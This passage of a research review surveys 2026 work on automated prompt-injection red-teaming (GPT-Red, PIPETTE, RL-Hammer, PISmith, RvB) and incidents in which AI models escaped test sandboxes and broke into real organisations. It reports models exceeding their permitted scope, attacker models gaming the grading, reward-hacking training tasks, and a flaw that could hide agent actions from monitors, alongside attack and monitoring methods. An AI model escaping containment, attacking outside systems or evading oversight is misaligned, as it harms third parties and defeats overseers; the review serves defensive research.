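After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the new model. In some tests, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6. Others used saved attacks, which could not adapt to the new model.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, attacking this model | 0.05% of attempts |
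| Indirect injections in the rebuilt contest | GPT-Red, attacking this model | Under 4% of attempts |
| People's attacks from the contest | Saved attacks | 0%, after correcting one marking error |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Saved attacks from a specialised attacker | 4.1% |
| Hardest held-out sets | Saved attacks, selected because they had worked | 11% to almost 50% |

Wallace and colleagues report the result in the last row as robustness, the share of attacks that failed, which ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Attacks in these sets therefore succeeded between 11% and almost 50% of the time, which is 220 to almost 1,000 times as often as an average direct injection by GPT-Red, shown in the first row.

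Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose the attacks. The 0.05% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones, while the hardest sets contain only attacks that had succeeded before. For one of these sets, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.

The attacks also differ in type. GPT-5.6 had plenty of training on direct injections, but the hardest sets contain indirect ones, some from tasks that OpenAI kept out of training. OpenAI held out one set of tasks from each main area, such as web search, and all of the more complex coding tasks. This makes the test stricter than one that uses variants of the same attack in both training and testing. But it means GPT-5.6 apparently didn't get this training for coding agents, which can do a lot of damage if an attacker takes control of them.

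Some of the remaining failures may be marking errors. Wallace and colleagues say that no model can score 100% on some tests because they contain wrong labels and ambiguous tasks. They don't say how many failures this explains, so it would be unwise to dismiss the 11% as noise.

The low figures have weaknesses too. Attacking models sometimes learned to exploit the marking instead of the target. In one case, the developer's rules banned certain symbols, and the attacking model's prompt called for a reply in a language whose script the marking software would count as a violation. One of OpenAI's direct tests consists of attacks that rely on unusual text and ambiguous rules. A model can score better on such a test by learning how the marking works, without becoming harder to fool in a real product.

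OpenAI reports that the success rate of the fake chain-of-thought attacks fell from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10% on the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's figures are slightly different, at 94.8% and 4.1%. But the test used saved attacks, so the result doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed after adapting the method to the new model.

MIT Technology Review reports that more than 90% of a group of GPT-Red's strongest saved attacks worked on GPT-5, from August 2025, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's result against people's contest attacks looks even better, but those attacks were months old by then, and Gray Swan had given each participating developer the attacks on its own models after the contest. Wallace and colleagues treat the contest attacks as a held-out test, and GPT-5.6 may well have resisted them without having seen them, but new attacks by the same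 people would be a stronger test.

The result for the rebuilt contest is more informative because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to each model. Attack success fell steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. The rate for GPT-5.6, under 4%, is not directly comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, because OpenAI describes the 84% as a share of scenarios, while the GPT-5.6 rate is an average over attempts. The test also left out safeguards outside the model, so a complete product might block more attacks.

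OpenAI ran the tests with a high level of reasoning, so the results may not hold when the model uses less. The company says the training did not reduce normal capabilities or make the model refuse legitimate requests more often. The reward design makes this plausible, but the post gives no refusal rates.

### What 0.05% means after a thousand attempts

If each direct injection had an independent 0.05% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give about a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9995^1,000), and an attacker would need nearly 1,400 attempts for an even chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a success rate of about 3.8% for indirect injections in the rebuilt contest. At that rate, 18 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and 100 about a 98% chance.

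The attempts are not independent, as Anthropic's figures for repeated attacks showed earlier. Suppose GPT-5.6 always failed in one environment out of 2,000 and never in the others. The average success rate would still be 0.05%, but an attacker would succeed on the first attempt in the weak environment and never succeed anywhere else. OpenAI could help readers distinguish this from a small risk everywhere by publishing the share of environments in which GPT-Red succeeded at least once and the number of attempts it made in each.

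The kind of product also matters. Someone who types 1,000 direct injections into a chatbot gives OpenAI many chances to notice and close the account, but an indirect injection on a popular web page may reach thousands of agents without the attacker sending anything to OpenAI.

### Injections that copy themselves

OpenAI has since used the same methods to look for a new kind of threat. In September 2026 it disclosed prompt injections that make an agent copy the attack into its own output. If an agent includes the attack in an email reply, the recipient's agent may read it and copy it again, much as a computer worm spreads. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the first case on 27 June.

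In the simulations, agents copied attacks into emails, files, code comments and Slack messages. Some attacks first made the agent do other damage, such as deleting a folder of reports or removing a security scan from a software build script. Cross notes that OpenAI's examples show only a single agent copying an attack, with no effects outside the simulations. In Microsoft's tests on its internal platform, however, a message spread from agent to agent.

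OpenAI's work is better evidence of how people and software can divide the search. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained with GPT-Red's usual goals plus a requirement that the attack make the target repeat it in a public output. People seem to have set the goal and left the software to find attacks that met it.

GPT-Red also deserves less credit than some headlines gave it. According to CBINEWS, a smaller attacker in the style of GPT-Red found the email and file attacks. Both the attacker and its target were based on GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary GPT-5.5 model found the Slack attack while working in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. OpenAI has added copying to the attacker's goals for training future models, which it expects to resist such attacks better.

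### Can the loop keep improving itself?

OpenAI calls this process a "flywheel" for safety. A more capable model makes a better attacker, which helps to train a more resistant model, and the next attacker then trains against that model, which is harder to attack. If this works, defences could improve as quickly as the models do, without a matching increase in human red-teaming.

The best evidence for the claim is a controlled experiment on a smaller model. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and became the most resistant to direct injections it had not seen. In the same series of experiments, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones, even against old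 versions of the defender, so the attacker was gaining general skill and not just learning to beat its latest opponent.

That experiment covers progress within one training run. There is weaker evidence for the larger claim that progress continues across successive generations. Attacks succeeded less often on each new model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, but those models differed in many other ways, and OpenAI has not compared GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red's attacks. It also has not yet published results showing that a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 finds serious weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

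A stronger defender could even make that next round of training harder. Wallace and colleagues expect future attackers to learn more from resistant models, which should be true as long as the attackers sometimes win. But reinforcement learning needs successes to reward, and an attacker that succeeds in 0.05% of attempts produces very few. OpenAI can reduce the problem by keeping older, weaker defenders in the training and by using the defender's probabilities to tell when a failed attack came close. Only another round of training can show whether these measures are enough.

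Another difficulty is that OpenAI builds the attacker, the defender and most of the tests. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and its opponents were other OpenAI models, so they may have had the same blind spots. If GPT-Red never produces a type of attack, GPT-5.6's training will lack it, and so will any test that relies on GPT-Red. The measured success rate of attacks would still fall. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red has not covered.

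GPT-Red has some known gaps. It had less training on images, attacks over several turns, and jailbreaks. Its usual threat model for agents limits it to one tool response or a few files, so it would not normally practise an attack that needs two separate emails. Its training also does not cover ordinary software flaws. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent combined such flaws with a hijack of the agent, and an attacker rewarded only for misleading the model would have found, at most, the hijack.

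OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that nobody can use it against other systems. Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked very promising, and that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. But she was assessing OpenAI's own results, and outsiders can't rerun the tests with GPT-Red. They can attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods, which would be a better check because those methods would not share GPT-Red's usual patterns of attack.

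The DTap tests described in the last section offer a partial check of this kind on earlier models. Their attacks succeeded slightly less often against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-5.2. How to interpret this difference depends on when OpenAI began training models with GPT-Red, and the company's two accounts disagree. OpenAI's post says it used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each model since GPT-5.3, while Wallace and colleagues say since GPT-5.2.

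If the post is right, GPT-5.2 came before this training and GPT-5.4 after it, yet the success rate of the outside attacks fell by only 4.5 percentage points. If the paper is right, both models had some of the training, so comparing them can't show its effect. The tests also came too early to cover GPT-5.6 or the finished GPT-Red. Repeating them on GPT-5.6, with attacks adapted to it, would show how well the model resists attackers other than the one that helped train it.

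## Whether finding more attacks makes a better defence

Google and OpenAI both train their models on successful attacks. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes a better defence. They used two automated attackers to collect prompt injections that worked on the same small models. They then retrained the models on each collection and attacked them with methods not used in the training. In three of four comparisons, the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack.

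### Two tools for collecting attacks

Both attackers are language models trained by reinforcement learning. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, RL-Hammer. It receives a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, and writes eight injections. Software puts each one in the text that a tool returns to the target model. An injection scores 1 if the target takes the desired action with the right details, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write injections like those that scored above the average of the eight.

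This method fails against a well-defended model because, if all eight injections score 0, none is better than the average and the attacker learns nothing. RL-Hammer therefore trains against an easy target and a hard one together, since a trick learned on the easy target sometimes works on the hard one. On a benchmark of simple agent tasks, it succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

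*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) handles the shortage of successes differently. While successes are rare, it rewards its attacker for keeping its wording unpredictable and gives each success up to five times as much weight in training. After training on only 100 question-answering examples, the attacker succeeded in an average of 87% of single attempts across 13 benchmarks against a small version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer. MetaSecAlign is one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

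### The larger collection and the weaker agent

He and colleagues ran both tools on 560 task pairs, each of which combines a user's request with an attacker's goal. They first attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282, although its settings allowed about 32,000 attempts, compared with about 16,000 for PISmith. The results were closer on Llama-8B, an open model from Meta, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the pairs and collected 1,783 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 25.18% and collected 1,671.

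The researchers then retrained each model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent reads text that contains an injection and learns to copy the actions the original model took when the injection was absent. In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions and earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

They tested the retrained agents on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks. One was a static attack that imitates the markers between messages in a conversation. The other two, TAP and the search attack that Nasr and colleagues had used, adapt to the target. The table shows the highest success rate of the three attacks against each agent, and the share of 97 ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

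| Model and retraining | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Ordinary tasks completed (RL-Hammer) | Ordinary tasks completed (PISmith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
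| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

The exception is Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning, where PISmith's larger collection did slightly better. The widest gap is in the first row, which Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives as 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40. If these were two independent samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. These results are good evidence that a larger collection does not necessarily make a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes a worse one.

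In the first row, the agent that was easier to hijack completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks and the safer one completed 53, so the safer agent may be harder to hijack partly because it does less. This problem is worse for Llama-8B. Its hijacking rates after fine-tuning look fairly low, but it completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2% before.

### How an attacker gets stuck on one trick

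He and colleagues attribute the result partly to mode collapse, in which a model in training narrows its output to a few patterns. Suppose an attacker can hijack an agent 60% of the time by claiming that the user's request is already complete. Another trick, which it has barely tried, works 10% of the time. Every success earns the same reward, so the first trick yields six times as much reward on average.

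Comparing attacks within a group makes this worse. Suppose that in a group of 16 attacks, two succeed with the familiar trick and three fail with a new one. Training makes the familiar trick more likely and the new one less likely, even if the new one only needed better wording. If all 16 attacks later succeed with the familiar trick, every score equals the average, and the scores no longer change the attacker's behaviour. It can keep using the trick on task after task, which adds hundreds of attacks to the collection but exposes only one weakness.

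Rewards for varied wording don't solve this. PISmith's bonus depends on entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over the possible next words. An attacker can keep its entropy high by phrasing the same trick in many ways. The bonus also shrinks once attacks succeed often enough, and by then the attacker has found a trick worth repeating.

Wen and colleagues tried four rewards for variety, based on either the words or the meaning of the attacks. Their attacker often earned these rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text at the start. It also often settled on a fixed opening and ending that suited almost any goal, which someone could copy and use without the attacker model. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against several defenders to avoid the same problem.

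### A reward for new strategies

He and colleagues built their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, which earns an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new strategy. To recognise new strategies, they use a small language model to describe each technique in a successful attack in general terms, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for a dictionary of 32 recurring strategies that can be combined to approximate them.

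When a new attack succeeds, the software selects the five strategies in the dictionary that match it best. A larger language model then grades from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. Rescaling the grade to a range from 0 to 1 gives the explainability score. The coverage reward is:

r_cov = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the dictionary already includes the false claim that the user's request is complete. An attacker sends the email assistant a new email that makes this claim in different words, and the assistant discloses the confidential contract. The grade is 5, so the explainability score is 1 and the coverage reward is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

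A second email also obtains the contract, but it disguises the attacker's goal as an entry in the assistant's own task records. The grader rates this disguise as critical (weight 2) and the email's polite tone and mention of a meeting as minor (weight 1 each). The known strategies explain only the two minor parts, or 2 of 4 points. That earns a grade of 2, which drops to 1, the lowest grade, because a critical part is unexplained. A grade of 1 gives an explainability score of 0, so the coverage reward is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A failed email would have earned 0, so the attacker can't get the reward by writing nonsense.

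The attacker still earns the ordinary reward for success, which has twice the weight of the coverage reward. The software compares the attacks in each group on each reward separately, so if six attacks all succeed and only one uses a new strategy, that one still scores higher than the other five. Every 25 training steps, the software adds the new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so a new strategy soon stops earning the coverage reward.

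With this reward, PIPETTE-Red collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-8B, more than either of the other tools. Retraining on them also gave the lowest hijacking rate in all four settings, so the size of a collection was not itself the problem. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after fine-tuning. For Llama-8B, the rates were 10.0% and 5.0%.

To test whether coverage explains the difference, He and colleagues built dictionaries from each tool's attacks as the collections grew, and measured how well each dictionary explained the unseen static attack on Qwen3-4B. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. PISmith's stopped improving early and sometimes fell. A growing collection can't lose a strategy, so a falling score probably means repeated tricks had crowded rarer ones out of the dictionary. The results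 support coverage as the explanation, but PIPETTE-Red was trained on this same kind of score, and nobody has checked the grader against human judgement.

PIPETTE-Red may also have found more varied attacks because it attacked more tasks, with twelve task pairs at each training step compared with four for the other two tools. Running it without the coverage reward would show how much the reward contributed. Retraining agents on equal-sized samples from each collection would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

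### Training the agent without making it useless

When He and colleagues retrain an agent by reinforcement learning, its reward is:

r_def = user's task completed × (1 − attacker's task completed)

The defenders that trained against GPT-Red earned rewards by the same rule. Suppose the email assistant has to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the contract to a stranger. The assistant earns 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 if it refuses to read the messages, and 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 if it writes the summary but also forwards the contract.

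Although refusing earns nothing, every agent trained with this reward alone completed fewer ordinary tasks than before. Even with PIPETTE-Red's attacks, Llama-8B's completion rate fell from 40.2% to 35.1%. One likely reason is that the agent gets a single score for the whole task. An assistant that spots the injection but stops before writing the summary gets 0, and so does one that forwards the contract, so the score doesn't show that the first needs to learn to keep working and the second to ignore instructions from strangers.

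PIPETTE-Blue, the second half of PIPETTE, adds two things to this training. First, the agent learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. RETA, one of the new defences in the second section, relies on a similar check. If a language model finds both checks in the agent's written reasoning, the agent earns a further reward.

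The other addition gives feedback on each token the agent writes. Software calculates how likely the token would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection, and how likely if it had been told to follow it. The software penalises a token that would be much more likely if the agent had been told to follow the injection, such as the start of a command to forward the contract, and rewards one that would be more likely if it had been told to ignore it. This works only during training, when the developer knows which part of the text is the injection.

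He and colleagues compared these steps on Qwen3-4B, using PIPETTE-Red's attacks for training and the static attack for testing:

| Training | Hijacked | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Defence reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| Defence reward and checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| Defence reward, checks and token feedback | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

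The defence reward provides most of the protection against hijacking, while the additions mainly help the agent finish its tasks. The final version completed three more ordinary tasks out of 97 than the original model. That difference is too small to show that training made the agent more useful, but there is no sign of the usual loss of usefulness.

The complete method also resisted the two adaptive attacks well on three models. The search attack, the stronger of the two, could make up to 248 attempts on each of the 40 task pairs.

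| Model | Hijacked before training | Hijacked after training | Ordinary tasks before | Ordinary tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

SecOPD, an earlier defence that also relies on training, left Qwen3.6-27B much easier to hijack than PIPETTE did, with a hijack rate of 30.0%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed to 84.5%. PIPETTE lowered the share of users' tasks that the model completed during the search attack from 97.5% to 90.0%.

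### How far these results reach

He and colleagues chose the 40 task pairs because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, since each pair takes up to about 250 attempts, but the resulting hijacking rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on other tasks. The sample is also small: the 10% rate for GPT-OSS-20B is four hijacked tasks, and a true rate of more than 20% could produce that result.

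The work is a preprint, its largest model has 27 billion parameters, and a model with only four billion wrote the adaptive attacks. In this test, the search attack broke MetaSecAlign on 12.5% of the task pairs, while Nasr and colleagues had broken it in 96% of their scenarios using the same kind of search with up to 800 queries. Some of this difference probably comes from the small model in the newer test, which often fails at ordinary tasks and may fail at the attacker's tasks too.

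A trained attacker might also succeed where a search fails. Yin and colleagues found that TAP, a search method, broke the small version of MetaSecAlign in 11% of attempts, while PISmith, a trained attacker, broke it in 87%. He and colleagues tested the finished agents only with prewritten attacks and searches, so we don't know how the agents would do against an attacker trained to beat them.

The searches also used their standard instructions, which don't mention PIPETTE, although He and colleagues' threat model assumes the attacker knows how the defence works. Someone who knew about the two checks would probably try to make the harmful action look like part of the user's request. He and colleagues didn't test the complete method against adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, the model with the 47.5% and 27.5% results.

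PIPETTE also runs only one round of attacks followed by one round of training. He and colleagues acknowledge that this can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained agent. They suspect that a second round might stall because the attacker would succeed too rarely to learn. Wallace and colleagues' GPT-Red may face the same problem. PISmith's extra weight on rare successes might help, since Yin and colleagues designed it for such cases.

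### Fixes that stop an attack by breaking the service

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) describes an experiment that did repeat the cycle. One agent attacks a system, another repairs it, and the first attacks the repaired version. Neither agent's model changes between rounds, so any lasting improvement is in the system itself.

The first target was a pharmacy management website with ten selected security flaws. The attacking agent had up to 30 turns to break in. It then wrote a report identifying the vulnerable file, the faulty code and the cause. The repairing agent changed the code, restarted the website and checked the result. If the repair failed, it could try up to three more times. The experiment ran for at most five rounds.

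Suppose the attacker breaks in through a page where pharmacists edit stock records. The repairing agent could fix how the page handles input, or it could delete the page. Either change stops the attack, but deleting the page also stops the pharmacists from editing their records. A team that only reran the attack would count either change as a successful repair.

Huang and colleagues therefore count a fix as true only if the attack fails and the service still works. Suppose attacks on nine of the ten flaws fail after the repairs, but six of those repairs break part of the website. The true-fix rate is 30%, but rerunning the attacks alone would give 90%. The defence reward in PIPETTE follows the same rule, since an agent that stops an attack earns nothing unless it also does the user's work.

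Huang and colleagues' formula for "fake" success counts every failed attack, including those stopped by true fixes. Their paper describes the measure more narrowly, as the share of cases where an attack fails only because the repair broke the service, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later technical report, repeats this description. The description matches a different measure in Huang and colleagues' paper, the service disruption rate.

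True fixes reached 80% in the third round and 90% in the fifth, and no repair disrupted the service. In a comparison system without an attacker, the disruption rate was as high as 60%. The total number of different successful attacks rose from five to seven, including some in later rounds that had been missed in the first. This is direct evidence that repetition helps, although it comes from one application with ten flaws.

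The comparison doesn't show how much repetition helped. The repairing agent learned from the attacker's reports where each flaw was and what caused it, while the comparison system had to find this out for itself. Good bug reports alone would make an agent less likely to delete the wrong file. Huang and colleagues could separate the effect of the reports from the effect of repetition by giving a repairing agent all the reports at once.

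In a second experiment, one set of models attacked a chatbot with jailbreaks over four rounds, while another wrote rules for the filter that protected it. After each round, the defenders used the successful jailbreaks to write more general rules, then tested these on harmless requests to catch any that were wrongly blocked. The filter withstood the attack for none of the harmful requests at first, and for 45% by the end. The average number of attempts per successful jailbreak rose from 1.5 to 11.1, and the filter still blocked almost no harmless requests. Newer versions of the filter also stopped more of the old attacks, so the new rules had not undone earlier repairs.

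The filter did far better against prewritten attacks. Its final version stopped 99% of one public set of jailbreaks, up from 96% at the start. But an attacker that could adapt still got past it on 55% of harmful requests.

A defence for agents can also stop attacks by preventing useful work. PromptGuard, a filter that He and colleagues tested alongside PIPETTE, discards a whole email or document if it detects an injection. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the success rate of the static attack to 0.2%, lower than PIPETTE's 1.4%. But the agent completed only 16.2% of users' tasks under attack, about half as many as with no defence.

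## Tests that reached real systems in 2026, and what the laboratories changed

Huang and colleagues ran their attacking agent against a practice website, where a break-in harmed nobody. In 2026, models from several developers attacked real organisations during similar tests of hacking ability. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four unnamed services (Fortune, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests in an outside partner's environment. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its own tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar events in tests by an outside partner.

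Most of these tests measured how well a model could hack, so the model was the attacker, not a product being red-teamed. Anthropic's models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, because testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards in the company's products would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

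Without those safeguards, the test environment has to contain the model, so it needs its own threat model, in which the attacker is the model under test. This attacker need not be malicious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers had told Claude it had no internet access. When Claude came across signs that the systems were real, it may have explained them away. According to Anthropic's account of Mythos 5, quoted in a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar, the model recognised that one action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

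The earliest of the three break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic didn't notice it for about three months. It began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Casar's office complains of no sign that Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the break-ins. The complaint seems fair, since Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, but admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

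### What stopped, and for how long

| Work that stopped | Length of the pause | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use internet tools | Varied, from just after the July incident | A safer way to run code, then a review of each type of work |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, red-teaming of the research environment and wider monitoring |
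| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | No live internet access, and repairs to flaws that red-teaming agents had found |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | New rules for the partners |
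| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A monitor that can stop a run, or a manual review |

OpenAI (2026) also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research prototype involved in the July incident. But neither company stopped all training. OpenAI continued with smaller runs under stricter controls, and was still holding back some experimental runs on 1 September.

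OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, contains the company's longest list of changes. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that an attacker who took over one part of the system could not use it to reach the internet. Even so, on 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. The new monitoring caught the failure, which led to the 11-day pause, little more than three weeks after the largest run had restarted.

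### How quickly the monitors react

OpenAI now uses small classifiers to check a model's internal activity at every token. They send suspicious cases to larger models, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the larger models find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

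OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI had studied the incident beforehand, so the test can't show how well the monitors detect unfamiliar behaviour. The September incident is better evidence because nobody had planned it. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began reviewing it three minutes later.

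IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The human decision to give that order is slower, since staff may take 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The control also might not stop a program that the model had already started.

Anthropic's new classifier acts sooner. When it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This depends on the classifier recognising the attempt, and Anthropic gives no figures for missed attempts or false alarms. Anthropic had to modify the classifier for training environments, because a model that earns less reward whenever a monitor stops it could learn to avoid detection.

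### Red-teaming the test environment

Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the environment meant to contain them. The agents looked for ways to escape their virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), reach the internet, and contact agents in other tasks. They found flaws of all three kinds, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and taught its monitors to look for agents trying to work together. Agents in training now use stored copies of web pages instead of live websites.

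This is continuous red-teaming with the test environment as the target. It needs repeating because a more capable model may find a way out that an earlier one missed. Using the strongest available models as attackers makes sense for the same reason, though shared blind spots are a risk, as with GPT-Red.

Outside reviewers found more weaknesses. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

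Anthropic had also been using its own models since before the July disclosures to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run code. But more red-teaming of these sandboxes would not have prevented the three break-ins, which happened in a partner's environment where the partner had left internet access open. When Anthropic later checked recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems. Models had used several configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

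### What a test plan now has to specify

Under Anthropic's rules for partners, an outside company testing whether a new model can break into a simulated business network should run the test in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model itself, and the company must check this before every evaluation.

The company should also have the model attack the sandbox before the evaluation. The model reviews the configuration for weaknesses. It then tries to get out, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, while people watch closely. If it succeeds, it has to stop and report. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because partners may run an evaluation thousands of times. If a model tries to escape in one run out of 1,000, there is a 98% chance that 20 trial runs will include no attempt, but 5,000 runs of the real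 test would produce about five.

The plan has to cover credentials as well. Anthropic wants partners to keep the keys that give access to the model outside the sandbox, so the model can't find and use them. OpenAI has reduced the number of accounts and services with permanent access to its research systems.

Every prompt should state the permitted targets and actions and the limits on network use. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that access is impossible. If the network is misconfigured, an instruction still applies, but a claim that access is impossible becomes false and may lead the model to treat a real system as part of the simulation. Testers should also check that the names they invent don't match those of real websites, as a fictional target's name did in one of Anthropic's incidents.

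Testers must also confirm that the task can be solved. If the intended target is offline, an agent may look for another way to succeed and attack something outside the test's scope.

Some tests need the internet, and for these the plan relies more on scope limits and monitoring. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so that test could not use a sealed sandbox. For unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its permitted scope.

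The stop procedure should name the software that can end a run and the people it alerts. Anthropic requires partners who run hacking tests in their own environments with reduced safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the test. The monitor must be given the test's scope, and it should end the run and notify a person if the model goes outside that scope. These rules don't apply to ordinary customers.

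Anthropic's list does not specify who should notify an outside organisation when a test reaches its systems. This gap is serious because an organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't look for damage or change its passwords. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began a broad review in July. A test plan should name the person responsible for such notices, set a deadline for sending them and provide for preserving the evidence. For training runs, OpenAI recommends storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

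Testers may also need to notify software makers. OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, while attacking OpenAI's environment. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI reported the flaw.

### Turning incidents into tests

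Better containment limits what a model can reach, but it doesn't explain why the model attacked. Anthropic acknowledges in a later account of the incidents that its checks before release gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It has since added a misconfigured hacking task that nobody can solve within the permitted scope, to see whether a model stops or goes beyond that scope.

Anthropic also investigated whether flawed training tasks could cause this behaviour. It trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on, or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training. This is good evidence that such tasks can contribute to the problem, but the experiment used only flawed tasks. In April, Anthropic had found problems in over 10% of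 its ordinary training tasks, including broken tasks, configuration errors and opportunities to cheat. It had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month to fix these problems.

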